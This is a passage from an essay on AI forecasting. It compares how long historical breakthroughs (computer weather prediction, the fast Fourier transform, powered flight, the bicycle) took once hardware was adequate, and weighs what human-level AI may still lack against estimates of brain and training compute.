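The US Army's ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, was running by the end of 1945. In the spring of 1950 Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft, John von Neumann and their colleagues used it to make four forecasts of the next day's weather over North America. Each forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so the team could only just keep pace with the weather.

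The first forecast came a little over four years after ENIAC and only two years after Charney's equations. Such a short wait is what we would expect from premise 3, but the idea was by then almost thirty years old, and people had repaired it in the meantime.

The repairs also reduced the computing power that the idea needed. The four forecasts took about a million multiplications and divisions. If a person with a desk calculator needed ten seconds for each, one forecast would take

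250,000 × 10 = 2.5 million seconds,

or 29 days. Some thirty people working at any one time, in shifts, could have done it in a day. That leaves out the additions and the copying, and the forecasts covered a smaller area than Richardson had in mind and only one layer of air. Still, a weather service with Charney's equations might have made such a forecast without any computer. When Richardson's idea became feasible therefore depended on the equations as well as the machines, just as the date for GPT-2 depends on the training methods.

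### Methods that people found and forgot

The fast Fourier transform is a quick way to break a series of measurements into waves of different frequencies. The plain method calculates each of N waves from all N measurements:

Xₖ = Σ xₙwᵏⁿ,

where w is a complex number that depends only on N. This takes about N² operations. The fast method splits the measurements into those with even numbers and those with odd numbers and transforms each half separately. If Eₖ and Oₖ are the results, then

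Xₖ = Eₖ + wᵏOₖ and Xₖ₊ₙ/₂ = Eₖ − wᵏOₖ,

where the subscript in the second formula is k plus half of N. Each half-length result serves twice, which saves almost half the work. Splitting the halves in the same way, and then the quarters, brings the total down to about N log₂N.

The fast Fourier transform reduces computation by a factor of N/log₂N, where N is the number of measurements. The reduction is at most a few-fold for a dozen measurements, about a hundredfold for 1,024, and about fifty-thousandfold for a million. Because the reduction grows with the number of measurements, the fast Fourier transform is a scale-dependent innovation, like the transformer.

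Carl Friedrich Gauss worked out the fast Fourier transform in about 1805, while calculating the orbits of asteroids. He did not publish it, and it appeared in Latin in his collected works in 1866. Gordon Danielson and Cornelius Lanczos published a version in 1942 for work with X-rays. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published it again, without knowing about Gauss, and this time programmers adopted it almost at once. The physicist Richard Garwin had pressed for the program because it could help detect Soviet nuclear tests in recordings of ground tremors.

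More powerful computers did eventually bring the method into use, as the timing claim would suggest. But by the early 1950s companies were already selling computers that could have used it. For more than ten years, programmers ran the slow version on expensive machines even though a faster one had been published.

Robert Gallager's low-density parity-check codes waited longer. An error-correcting code adds extra digits to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. Gallager, then a doctoral student at MIT, proposed in 1960 that each rule in the code should require a small group of digits to contain an even number of 1s. The receiver starts with a probability for each digit and uses the rules to correct it. If the other digits in a group have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on of being 1, the rule implies that the remaining digit is 0 with probability

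½[1 + (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂)…].

If two digits in a group of three each have a 10 per cent chance of being 1, the third is 0 with probability ½(1 + 0.8²), or 82 per cent. The receiver applies every rule to update the probabilities, and repeats this until they stop changing.

The codes work best when they are thousands of digits long, and computers of the early 1960s could test only short ones. Most engineers lost interest for three decades. In 1993 a French team announced turbo codes, whose decoders also pass probabilities back and forth, and which came close to the limit Claude Shannon had proved in 1948. David MacKay and Radford Neal then rediscovered Gallager's codes and showed that they performed about as well. Wi-Fi and 5G phones now use Gallager's codes.

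Inadequate hardware, the usual explanation, surely caused part of the delay. But it is hard to say when hardware became adequate, and the revival came just after turbo codes had shown that such methods could work. Engineers may have needed a reason to look again as much as they needed faster chips. As with Gallager's codes, somebody may have already published the missing component of human-level AI, and others may have dismissed it.

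### Powered flight

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew a steam-powered model aircraft for about a kilometre in 1896. The US War Department then gave him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a person, and the Smithsonian added roughly $20,000. His assistant Charles Manly developed a very light petrol engine. Orville and Wilbur Wright ran a bicycle shop in Ohio, and a mechanic there built their engine in about six weeks.

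Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, had already spent far more than the Wrights on a giant steam-powered aircraft in England. The figures for his machine are the least certain.

| | Engine power | Engine weight with accessories | Horsepower per pound | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim, 1894 | 360 hp | about 2,000 lb | 0.18 | at least £20,000 | Lifted off its test rails and broke |
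| Langley, 1903 | 52 hp | 208 lb | 0.25 | about $70,000 | Fell into the Potomac twice |
| Wrights, 1903 | 12 hp | about 180 lb | 0.07 | about $1,000 | Flew four times, for up to 59 seconds |

Langley's aircraft and the Wrights' each weighed about 750 pounds with a pilot. Langley's engine was more than four times as powerful, and he had about seventy times as much money. His aircraft crashed for the second time on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights flew.

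The Wrights had concentrated on control. From 1899 they worked on twisting the wings so that one side lifted more than the other, which let the pilot bank and turn. They tested about 200 small wing shapes in a wind tunnel and made hundreds of glides in 1902 before they fitted an engine. Langley went straight from models to a full-sized machine, and his pilot had never flown.

Poor control may not be why Langley's machine crashed. It came down as it left its catapult, and people still argue about whether the launching gear caught it or the frame gave way. Glenn Curtiss made short hops in it in 1914, but only after modifying it. Even with a better launch, Manly would have had to learn to steer in the air with controls much cruder than the Wrights'.

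### Birds, planes and human-level AI

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo uses flight to support a forecast much like Dirichlet-to-Neumann's. He imagines an optimist in the late 1800s who predicts flying machines within a few years once engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. A sceptic objects that nobody understands how birds steer, or how they soar without flapping. The modern optimist predicts human-level AI within a few years once networks are as large as the brain and train for as long as a human lifetime, and the modern sceptic lists features of the brain that AI lacks.

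Kokotajlo's research assistant collected figures for historical engines. Power-to-weight ratios had been rising, and the Wrights flew at about the time engines reached the level of bird muscle. Kokotajlo concluded that insight and experiment determined who invented flight, but not the decade in which it was invented. He had guessed this before he saw the data, which makes it more convincing than a pattern found afterwards would have been. His date for when engines became good enough for flight also does not depend on the Wrights' success.

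The threshold seems to have come somewhat earlier, since Maxim's steam engines produced more power per pound than the Wrights' engine. The wait was therefore at least nine years. Kokotajlo notes that much of his steam data gives the weight of whole locomotives, which makes steam engines look worse than they were. The claim about the decade still roughly holds. Alberto Santos-Dumont flew in Paris in 1906 with an aircraft very different from the Wrights', although people in France had heard about their gliders. Without the Wrights, powered flight would probably have come just a few years later.

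He can fairly ask a sceptic such as Harth to show both that human-level AI needs the missing feature and that researchers will not find it soon after they have enough compute. Planes never needed to flap or to use energy as efficiently as birds do. They did need control, but that turned out to be easier than a sceptic in 1895 might have expected. Pointing out that language models lack a thought assessor does not show either.

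There are several problems with using the analogy to predict a date. The most important is that people could work out the engine power that flight required. An aircraft needs enough thrust to overcome drag, and the power is

thrust × airspeed ÷ propeller efficiency.

An airplane that needs about 90 pounds of thrust to fly at 44 feet a second needs an engine that delivers 5,280 foot-pounds a second, or 9.6 horsepower, if its propellers turn three-quarters of the engine's power into thrust. The Wrights made similar estimates before they built their engine. Nobody has an equivalent formula for a component of human-level AI that has no design.

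Kokotajlo also argues that extra power makes a working design easier to find. He does not claim that it rescues a bad design, such as Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine, which would not have worked even with an engine a hundred times stronger. But he thought that strong enough engines would have allowed very simple aircraft even without the Wrights, such as a U-shaped craft with rotors at the tips and a low centre of gravity to steady it. He later admitted that this was wrong. The rotors tilt with the craft, so their thrust does not push it upright again, however low the weight hangs, and surplus power does not solve this control problem. The mistake made him take somewhat more seriously the possibility that AI researchers are missing important insights.

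People could have learned to steer in gliders, without engines, fifty years before the Wrights did, because George Cayley built a glider that carried a man in 1853. Few tried, perhaps because gliders that could not stay up for long seemed to have little use. Better engines may have helped mainly by making flight look achievable, which drew people to the problems that remained. Abundant compute could likewise make human-level AI look achievable and draw people to its remaining problems, even if it gives no direct help with the missing component.

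Kokotajlo himself calls flight weak evidence. He wanted someone to study other cases in which people tried to build something that already existed in nature, because one case cannot show whether it is typical.

Aviation also had more than one threshold. The first planes could fly only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop Atlantic crossing takes about 1,600 miles. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that planes kept getting faster while their range was still too short to compete with ships. When two pilots made the crossing in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Until then, aircraft had been missing from transatlantic speed records for sixteen years. An AI system that lacks one of two necessary components could look just as unpromising until the second one arrives.

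### The bicycle

Karl von Drais, a German forest official, built a steerable wooden two-wheeler in 1817. The rider sat between the wheels and pushed himself along with his feet. Pedals became common in the 1860s, when French makers fixed them to the front wheel. The modern layout, with a chain driving the back wheel, became popular after John Kemp Starley's Rover of 1885.

Wheelwrights could have made Drais's machine centuries earlier, and craftsmen had known about cranks since the Middle Ages. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, asked in 2019 why the bicycle took so long to appear. He thought a bicycle good enough to sell probably needed better metalworking, since wooden wheels are heavy and cranks and chains must be light and strong. He also pointed out that earlier inventors had mostly tried to build four-wheeled carriages for several people, and he thought general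 economic and cultural conditions mattered a good deal.

Other explanations are less general. Roads were rough, and horses already provided transport. The historian Hans-Erhard Lessing connects Drais's machine with the harvest failures that followed the 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora and made horses expensive to feed. Riders may also have doubted that they could balance for long with both feet off the ground.

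If materials explain the delay, the bicycle was not really feasible until the 1860s and the wait was short, but if people had been trying the wrong design or were not interested, the wait was long. A wooden bicycle would have been possible in 1817, though perhaps there would have been little demand for it, so the measured lag depends heavily on whether such a crude version counts.

### How the waits compare

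The waits range from a couple of years to more than two centuries, and they depend heavily on what people already had when the equipment became available.

| Breakthrough | Equipment adequate | Breakthrough made | Wait in years | What people had at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunspots through a telescope | 1608 | 1610–1611 | 2–3 | Something to look at |
| Weather forecast by computer | 1945 | 1950 | 4–5 | An old method that needed repair |
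| Powered flight | by 1894 | 1903 | at least 9 | A known problem and some gliders |
| Fast Fourier transform in wide use | early 1950s | 1965 | 10–15 | A forgotten method |
| Successful bicycle with pedals | 1817 or later | 1860s | up to 50 | A two-wheeler without pedals |
| Biological samples in ice-free frozen water | 1931 | early 1980s | about 50 | A microscope that damaged the samples |
| Neptune as a planet | 1612 | 1846 | 234 | A sighting that nobody understood |

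The shortest waits came when people needed only to look, or when they already had most of a method. Neither describes the thought assessor. Flight is the closest match, because people knew what was missing and several of them were trying to supply it. The wait there was roughly a decade. The electron microscope is a less hopeful match, because biologists knew for decades that their samples dried out and burned without knowing how to prevent it.

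### Several inventors at once

If several people find the same thing independently, it probably did not depend on a single genius. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 inventions that two or more people made independently at about the same time. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that inventions become inevitable once the preconditions are in place. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton counted 261 cases. According to an article by Brian Potter, reprinted in (Roughly) Daily, Merton added that people had discovered this pattern many times since the early nineteenth century.

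In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. Compute supplies the tools, and the money going into AI may supply the attention. Harth and his critics disagree about whether the necessary knowledge has accumulated.

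Ogburn and Thomas listed a case only if at least two people had succeeded. As Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, such a list cannot show how many inventions had a single inventor, so it shows that multiple discovery is possible but not how common it is.

Simultaneous discoveries are difficult to count more systematically outside science. INSEAD Knowledge describes a method that finds them by looking for scientific papers that others regularly cite together, which works because scientists often share credit between teams. Inventors work under different rules, so the method does not carry over to technology.

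Multiple discovery can also involve very long waits. Merton included scientists who repeated a discovery made years earlier by someone else. The fast Fourier transform would count, even though Gauss found it 160 years before Cooley and Tukey. Likewise, the fact that the transformer had rivals in 2016 and 2017 does not explain why nobody was working on such designs in 2012.

### Do new tools lead to discoveries?

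Historians have long disagreed about whether tools or ideas drive science. Thomas Kuhn, who wrote about scientific revolutions, is associated with the view that ideas do. Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings contrasts this with the view of the physicist Freeman Dyson and the historian Peter Galison, who gave instruments a much larger role. The microscope supports their view, since it is hard to imagine biology without it.

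Alexander Krauss analysed more than 750 major discoveries, including every one that won a Nobel Prize, and concluded that new tools and methods were the main cause. According to the outline of his book, this is because new tools let researchers see, measure and imagine things they could not before. AcademicJobs reports that his finding challenges the belief that luck, large teams or huge budgets are enough by themselves.

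The finding supports premise 3 less than it may seem to, because Krauss counts methods as well as instruments as tools, and a missing component would be a method. On his account, both the graphics chip and attention could be tools that triggered later progress.

He also started from discoveries and worked back to the tools behind them. Even if every great discovery had followed a new tool, only one new tool in fifty might have led to a great discovery, or most of the successful ones might have taken decades. To find out how soon discoveries follow, someone would have to list new tools as they appeared and record whether and when each led to a discovery.

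### Sudden jumps in technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and measured each one in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new machine that reaches 800 now delivers 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years early.

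AI Impacts' researchers chose cases that looked likely to contain jumps. According to their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they began with around ninety suggestions. The finished study covers 38 trends in about 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contained a jump of at least ten years, and twelve (32 per cent) had at least one jump of more than a century that also stood out clearly from the earlier trend. Because they selected for likely jumps, the researchers treat this share as an upper limit for technology in general. Even in these trends, only 1.4 per cent of new data points were jumps of that kind.

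In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere looked at a broader sample of 50 technologies and judged that 12 had shown a "big" jump. If a closer look confirmed a third of those as large and clear, the share would be 8 per cent, and one reader thought even that might be too high.

The AI trends in the study were fairly smooth. AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress in the strength of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet did not produce one in image recognition either, though that comparison uses only two earlier years of contest results.

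A large jump in performance doesn't mean that a technology arrived soon after adequate hardware did. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, was one of the largest jumps in the study, equal to more than 2,000 years of earlier progress in the speed of short messages. It failed after about a month. The next working cable came eight years later, and Grace attributes most of that delay to a lack of support. Investors had lost confidence, but the businessman Cyrus Field kept raising money and starting new companies until one succeeded. She thinks his persistence may have changed the date by years. If so, the cable is evidence against the idea that every technology arrives as soon as the hardware does.

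One breakthrough also doesn't guarantee another. Egyptian builders went from a pyramid 62.5 metres tall to one of 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, lost money for years, and by many measures remained the largest ship ever built for four decades. Builders probably could have gone further in both cases but had no good reason to. AI companies do have a reason to continue, so these examples are more useful as warnings about assuming that any trend will continue than as warnings about AI in particular.

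### Thresholds after which nothing came

All these studies start from breakthroughs that happened. If equipment became good enough for a new idea in a hundred cases, people might make the idea work within ten years in thirty of them, take longer in another thirty, and never succeed in the other forty. A history of technology would contain only the sixty successes, half of them quick, so its readers would put the chance of a quick success at 50 per cent instead of the true 30.

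Nobody knows how often adequate hardware has failed to produce a breakthrough. Flapping flight is one of the few visible failures. Engines surpassed bird muscle more than a century ago, and experimenters have built machines that take off by flapping and fly for a few seconds, but there is still no practical passenger aircraft of this kind. Kokotajlo quotes a history of such machines that calls a full theory of flapping "an outstanding problem". The failure went almost unnoticed because people could fly in fixed-wing aircraft instead.

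Human-level AI may also have more than one possible design, in which case a failure of Harth's thought assessor would matter as little as the failure of flapping wings did. If there is only one, the historical cases are consistent with a wide range of waits. A wait of under ten years is quite plausible for a known problem that many people are working on, but several decades would not be unusual.

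## What might still be missing, and how much compute it would need

Premise 4, that the compute for human-level AI exists or soon will, is hard to check because people disagree about what today's systems lack, or whether they lack anything. The Wrights, by contrast, could calculate how much engine power their aeroplane needed before they built it. The best-known estimates of the compute needed for human-level AI start from the human brain. One modern chip may already do as many operations a second as a brain does, but estimates for training a human-level system range from less compute than laboratories already use to far more than anyone could buy.

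### Candidates for the missing component

Harth thinks the missing piece may be the thought assessor, the part of the mind that judges ideas. In *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, he ranked by difficulty the kinds of sequential reasoning it would help with. He thought language models could do a little when the result was easy to check. They were worse when it was not, such as when choosing which research problem to spend the next few years on, and worse still at inventing new concepts.

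Harth credits the idea for this division to Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain. One example of the kind of concept they mean is "dietary fibre", a single name for many different molecules that made nutrition easier to think about. Harth also gives a theorem in algebra that OpenAI's GPT-4o proved in two sentences. The proof is so short because mathematicians had already built the concepts it uses, and he reckons that they had done 99 per cent of the work. A commenter agreed, and did not expect AI to develop concepts that build on one another like this from scratch without a new approach.

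Others think the missing piece is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. It can take notes and reread them, but it does not get better at a job over several months as an employee does. Patel argued in a 2025 essay that this is a large part of why companies find it hard to replace office workers with models. One commenter under Harth's post suspected that thought assessment was the wrong thing to focus on, because judging a thought does little good if the system cannot change how it thinks.

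Another commenter thought the fixed parameters were mostly a commercial choice. A company spreads its costs by serving one model to everybody, and its customers want a chatbot that behaves the same from day to day. The company could instead train a small add-on for each customer, with a few per cent as many parameters as the model, on thousands or millions of tokens rather than trillions. Training on 10 million tokens instead of 10 trillion takes about a millionth of the compute. If add-ons were enough for continual learning, a lack of compute would not be delaying it, but the commenter doubted that they were.

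Sutskever suggests that what is missing may be generalisation. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he said that models learn far less than people do from the same experience, and he was puzzled that they did so well on tests and so poorly at ordinary work. A model asked to fix a bug may introduce a second one and, when told about that, bring back the first. He also discussed value functions, which estimate how well things are going before the outcome is known, and described a man who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. This ability to judge a plan while carrying it out is close to Harth's thought assessor. Sutskever would not say how he hoped to supply what was missing.

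Yann LeCun, whose 1989 digit-reader Karpathy rebuilt, thinks AI needs a world model, a component that predicts what will happen if the system acts in a certain way. Alliancy (2026), in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, quotes him as calling language models "not a viable path" to that goal. In the design he proposes, one network turns what the system observes into a summary s, and another predicts the next summary from the current one and an action a:

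ŝₜ₊₁ = P(sₜ, aₜ).

Training reduces the distance between the predicted summary and the real one. Because the network predicts summaries rather than every pixel, it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. To plan, the system tries out actions in the model and picks those with the best predicted result. LeCun has often pointed out that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much as the text used to train a large language model.

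These candidates overlap. Somebody who can predict the result of a plan can also judge it, and a system that learned from its own work might develop better judgement. One discovery might therefore fill several of the gaps, but if the gaps are separate, researchers have to fill them all.

### Whether larger transformers are enough

Many researchers expect larger models and more reinforcement learning to supply all of this. They base this partly on how models perform when they write out their reasoning.

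A transformer can do only a fixed number of consecutive steps for each token. Each layer works from the results of the layer below, so a network with 100 layers gets 100 layers of processing before it must produce an output. Commenters worked this out under Cole Wyeth's post *My model of what is going on with LLMs* (2025), which argued that training a model to predict the next token makes deliberation nearly impossible. One commenter pointed out that attention lets later tokens use what the network computed at earlier ones, so training rewards the network for storing information that will help many words later. Wyeth accepted this. But a longer text gives the network more to look up without adding consecutive steps for each token.

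Writing removes the limit, because each token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can do up to a million layers of processing in a row. Woodruff and colleagues (2026), whose study Gwern lists in his *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, estimated that without writing out their reasoning, leading models succeed half the time on problems that take a person about three minutes.

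Long chains bring another difficulty. If each step has a chance e of going wrong and nothing corrects the mistakes, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

At an error rate of 1 per cent per step, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun has used this calculation to argue against language models. But if the model corrects 99 of every 100 mistakes, the effective error rate falls to 0.01 per cent and the same chain succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Harth thought errors mattered little to a person who spends a month on a problem, as long as the person corrects them reliably. It is still unclear whether a model can learn to correct its mistakes that reliably without a specialised part.

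One of Harth's readers saw no reason why a model couldn't learn to divide up problems, since companies can have it attempt a problem many times, compare the attempts, and reward the divisions that most often lead to correct answers. The reader added that people must have got the ability from somewhere, and that the brain is unlikely to have much special machinery for it. Harth replied that he thinks the brain has a great deal of such machinery, and that otherwise he would expect a thought assessor to be much easier to build. Another reader thought that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is mostly the same all over and that the machinery for assessing thoughts is quite small. Neither side offered much evidence from neuroscience.

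In the discussion under Wyeth's post, Vladimir Nesov gave a simpler reason not to give up on scaling. Every large increase in training compute up to then had produced a clearly better model, so anyone who expected the next one not to was predicting the first exception. He estimated that GPT-4 was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and expected a $150 billion system in 2028 to allow 5 × 10²⁸, roughly 2,000 times as much.

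### Harth's forecast after February 2025

Test results over the next twenty months went against Harth's expectations. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult unpublished mathematics problems, and its fourth tier is research-level. ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in small games without instructions, all of which people can solve.

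| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) | at least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) |
| FrontierMath, tier 4 | about 5% (best model, July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The first horizon comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and the second from its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026). QbitAI reports the mathematics scores in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and the ARC Prize Foundation published the game scores in *ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (both 2026). Epoch AI corrected many of the mathematics problems in June 2026, so the scores are not for quite the same problems.

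Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the designs of these models. In the designs that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do publish, the network is still mostly a transformer, sometimes with recurrent layers of the parallel kind mixed in. As far as outsiders can tell, no company has added a separate thought assessor.

A commenter on Harth's post had expected time horizons to double every four to six months, but Harth did not think doubling in any fixed period was plausible. He expected the number of steps models can reliably complete to grow by perhaps one every fixed number of months. Because people take more than twice as long to do twice as many steps, horizons would then grow faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon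 of one hour. That is a doubling every three and a half months, even faster than the commenter expected.

Harth's model can fit that only with strange numbers. He put the models of February 2025 at four steps, up from roughly none in June 2023, which is one more step every five months. At that rate, they would have reached 6.4 steps a year later, a 1.6-fold increase. For that to produce a twelvefold increase in horizon, doubling the number of steps in a task would have to multiply the time a person needs by almost forty. The numbers on his scale were arbitrary, so this doesn't refute his model, but it is hard to think of ordinary work where that is true.

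When METR published its first paper on time horizons in March 2025, Harth wrote in *All of Rafael Harth's Comments + Replies* that he did not consider the measure a reasonable way to assess ability at long tasks, and predicted that "this paper is not going to age well". So far, the trend the paper reported has held or accelerated. But METR now calls readings above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

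Harth proposed instead to test whether language models can tell which views make more sense on a non-formal topic such as philosophy, where nobody can run an experiment or check a proof. In his experience, models repeated whatever view was popular. He also admitted that he badly wants language models to matter less than they seem to, and worries that this may cloud his judgement.

Wyeth's post, published on the same day as Harth's, was equally sceptical. He wrote that language models had contributed no new insight to any science, and said in the comments that he would completely change his mind if one became the main contributor to a correct and somewhat original paper in physics or mathematics. A year later, the computer scientist Donald Knuth reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026). By then Wyeth had also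 lost a bet about how well that model would score, and wrote that he now thought very short timelines were more likely than not.

### What these tests leave out

The results are mainly evidence about the kind of reasoning that Harth rated as easiest. FrontierMath problems have known solutions to check answers against, and METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with a clear test of success. ARC-AGI-3's games come closer to what he had in mind, because the player has to form an idea of the rules, but the rules are simple enough for an ordinary person to work out in one sitting.

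Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a similar distinction but is much more optimistic. It predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will succeed half the time on some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades. The prediction covers only tasks that are easy and cheap to check and do not need many new ideas.

Harth's standard for human-level AI was that it outdo what a smart person can figure out in ten years. Ten years of work is about 20,000 hours, which is 1,250 times the longest time horizon METR has measured, or a little over ten doublings. If horizons kept doubling as fast as they did in the year after his post, that would take about three years. But nobody has measured anything near that length, and ten-year projects require far more of what he thought models could not do, such as choosing a direction, noticing months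 later that it was wrong, and coining terms to describe the problem.

The games also provide some evidence about continual learning. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the software that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to test every company's models. On the same day, it scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Keeping better track of earlier events therefore closed most of the gap without changing the model's parameters. This may not work for a job that lasts a year, even if it does for a game that lasts an hour.

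### How much a brain computes

If the human brain has the missing component, we can put a rough upper limit on the compute it needs to run, even without knowing what it is. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) compares several ways to estimate how much computation the whole brain does, including any thought assessor.

One of them counts signals. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions through which neurons affect one another. If each passes on 0.1 to 1 signals a second, and imitating the effect of a signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the range is

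from 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP a second.

Another method uses the brain's energy consumption to estimate an upper limit. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second was more likely than not enough to match the brain, and that there was less than a 10 per cent chance of needing more than 10²¹. He added that this would also require the right software, which might be very hard to create.

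Carlsmith's middle estimate is ten times Moravec's and about what one H100 chip can do. Memory is a bigger obstacle. If a brain-like network needed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, it would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100s. Companies own hundreds of thousands of these chips, so unless Carlsmith's estimate is far too low, they can already run something with the brain's capacity. They may not be able to train it, though, because it would start without whatever evolution built into a newborn's brain.

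### From a brain to a training run

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much compute training would take in a 2020 report on what she called biological anchors. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, she estimated how much computation the brain does and how much it would take to train a network of that capacity with current knowledge, then allowed for better methods, cheaper chips and larger budgets.

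The lowest of her anchors is a human lifetime. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so

10¹⁵ FLOP a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

The highest estimate is based on evolution. If all the animals alive at one time together did about 10²⁵ FLOP a second for 10¹⁶ seconds, producing the human brain took about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra gave most weight to anchors in between, which assume that a brain-sized network learns as inefficiently as today's networks do. The training compute is then

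F × H × D,

where F is the compute for one second of the network's experience, H is how many seconds must pass before the training method can tell whether the network did better or worse, and D is the number of such trials. In round numbers close to hers, F is 10¹⁶ and D is 10¹⁵. With feedback every second, training takes 10³¹ FLOP. If the network has to work for a day before anyone can judge the result, it takes about 10³⁶. The weighted combination of all the anchors had its middle at about 10³⁵ FLOP with the methods of 2020.

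| | FLOP |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ |
| A human lifetime | 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Largest training run of 2026 (extrapolated) | about 2 × 10²⁷ |
| $150 billion system of 2028 (Nesov's forecast) | 5 × 10²⁸ |
| Cotra's middle estimate, with the methods of 2020 | 10³⁵ |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ |

Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Companies no longer publish these numbers, so the extrapolated figure assumes that the largest training runs have grown 3.6-fold a year since GPT-4 came out.

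The largest training runs have therefore used perhaps 2,000 times as much compute as a human brain does in a lifetime. Either people inherit a great deal from evolution that a network has to learn, or the brain learns in a much better way than any network. If the brain does learn in a better way, the missing component may need no more compute than laboratories had in 2022.

### Twelve more orders of magnitude

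In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo used Cotra's middle estimate to ask whether transformative AI would have arrived by the end of 2020 if every computer had become a trillion times faster in 2016. A project that really used 10²³ FLOP could then have used 10³⁵. Cotra's numbers imply a chance of about 50 per cent. Kokotajlo put it at 90 per cent, or 99 per cent if he ignored what other people thought.

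He described five projects that such computers would allow. One would train a transformer with 10¹⁷ parameters on 10¹⁷ pieces of text, sound and video, which would take 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP by the six-operation rule. Another would simulate human brains neuron by neuron. A simulated brain would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP a second, or at most 10²⁵ for a year of life, so the budget would cover ten billion simulated years of searching for settings that produce intelligence.

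Simulating evolution is the project most relevant to a missing component. If current networks lack something that nobody can name, researchers could breed creatures for intelligence in a virtual world and wait for it to appear. They wouldn't need to understand what is missing, so enough compute can replace an idea. Cotra estimates that simulating evolution would take a million times the budget. Kokotajlo hoped to save that much by starting from large-brained animals, making big brains need little food and rewarding the creatures for solving puzzles.

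But 10³⁵ FLOP is about 50 million times the largest run of 2026. Few people in the argument over Harth's post would deny that this much compute might be enough without new ideas. They disagree about what the next thousandfold increase will bring, and Kokotajlo's thought experiment does little to settle that.

### What happened to the forecast

Cotra's report put the most likely dates around the 2050s, which now looks late to most people who make such forecasts. Alexander found in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that Cotra had been nearly right about how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper. Her large error was to assume that better algorithms would make training 30 per cent more efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figures imply 200 per cent.

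Combined with the growth in hardware, her assumptions made effective compute grow 3.6-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold on the later figures. Going from GPT-3 to 10³⁵ FLOP means 11.5 tenfold increases. At a steady 3.6-fold a year that takes 21 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes 11. (Her own dates were later than this implies, partly because she expected growth to slow down.)

Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68 per cent a year. She assumed a lower rate because a broad ability might improve more slowly than performance on a narrow test. Alexander thinks progress looked slow because matching AlexNet had become easy, and methods improve faster on tasks at the limit of what AI can do. The MIT experiments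 with LSTMs are consistent with his explanation, and suggest that some of the 200 per cent depends on compute continuing to grow.

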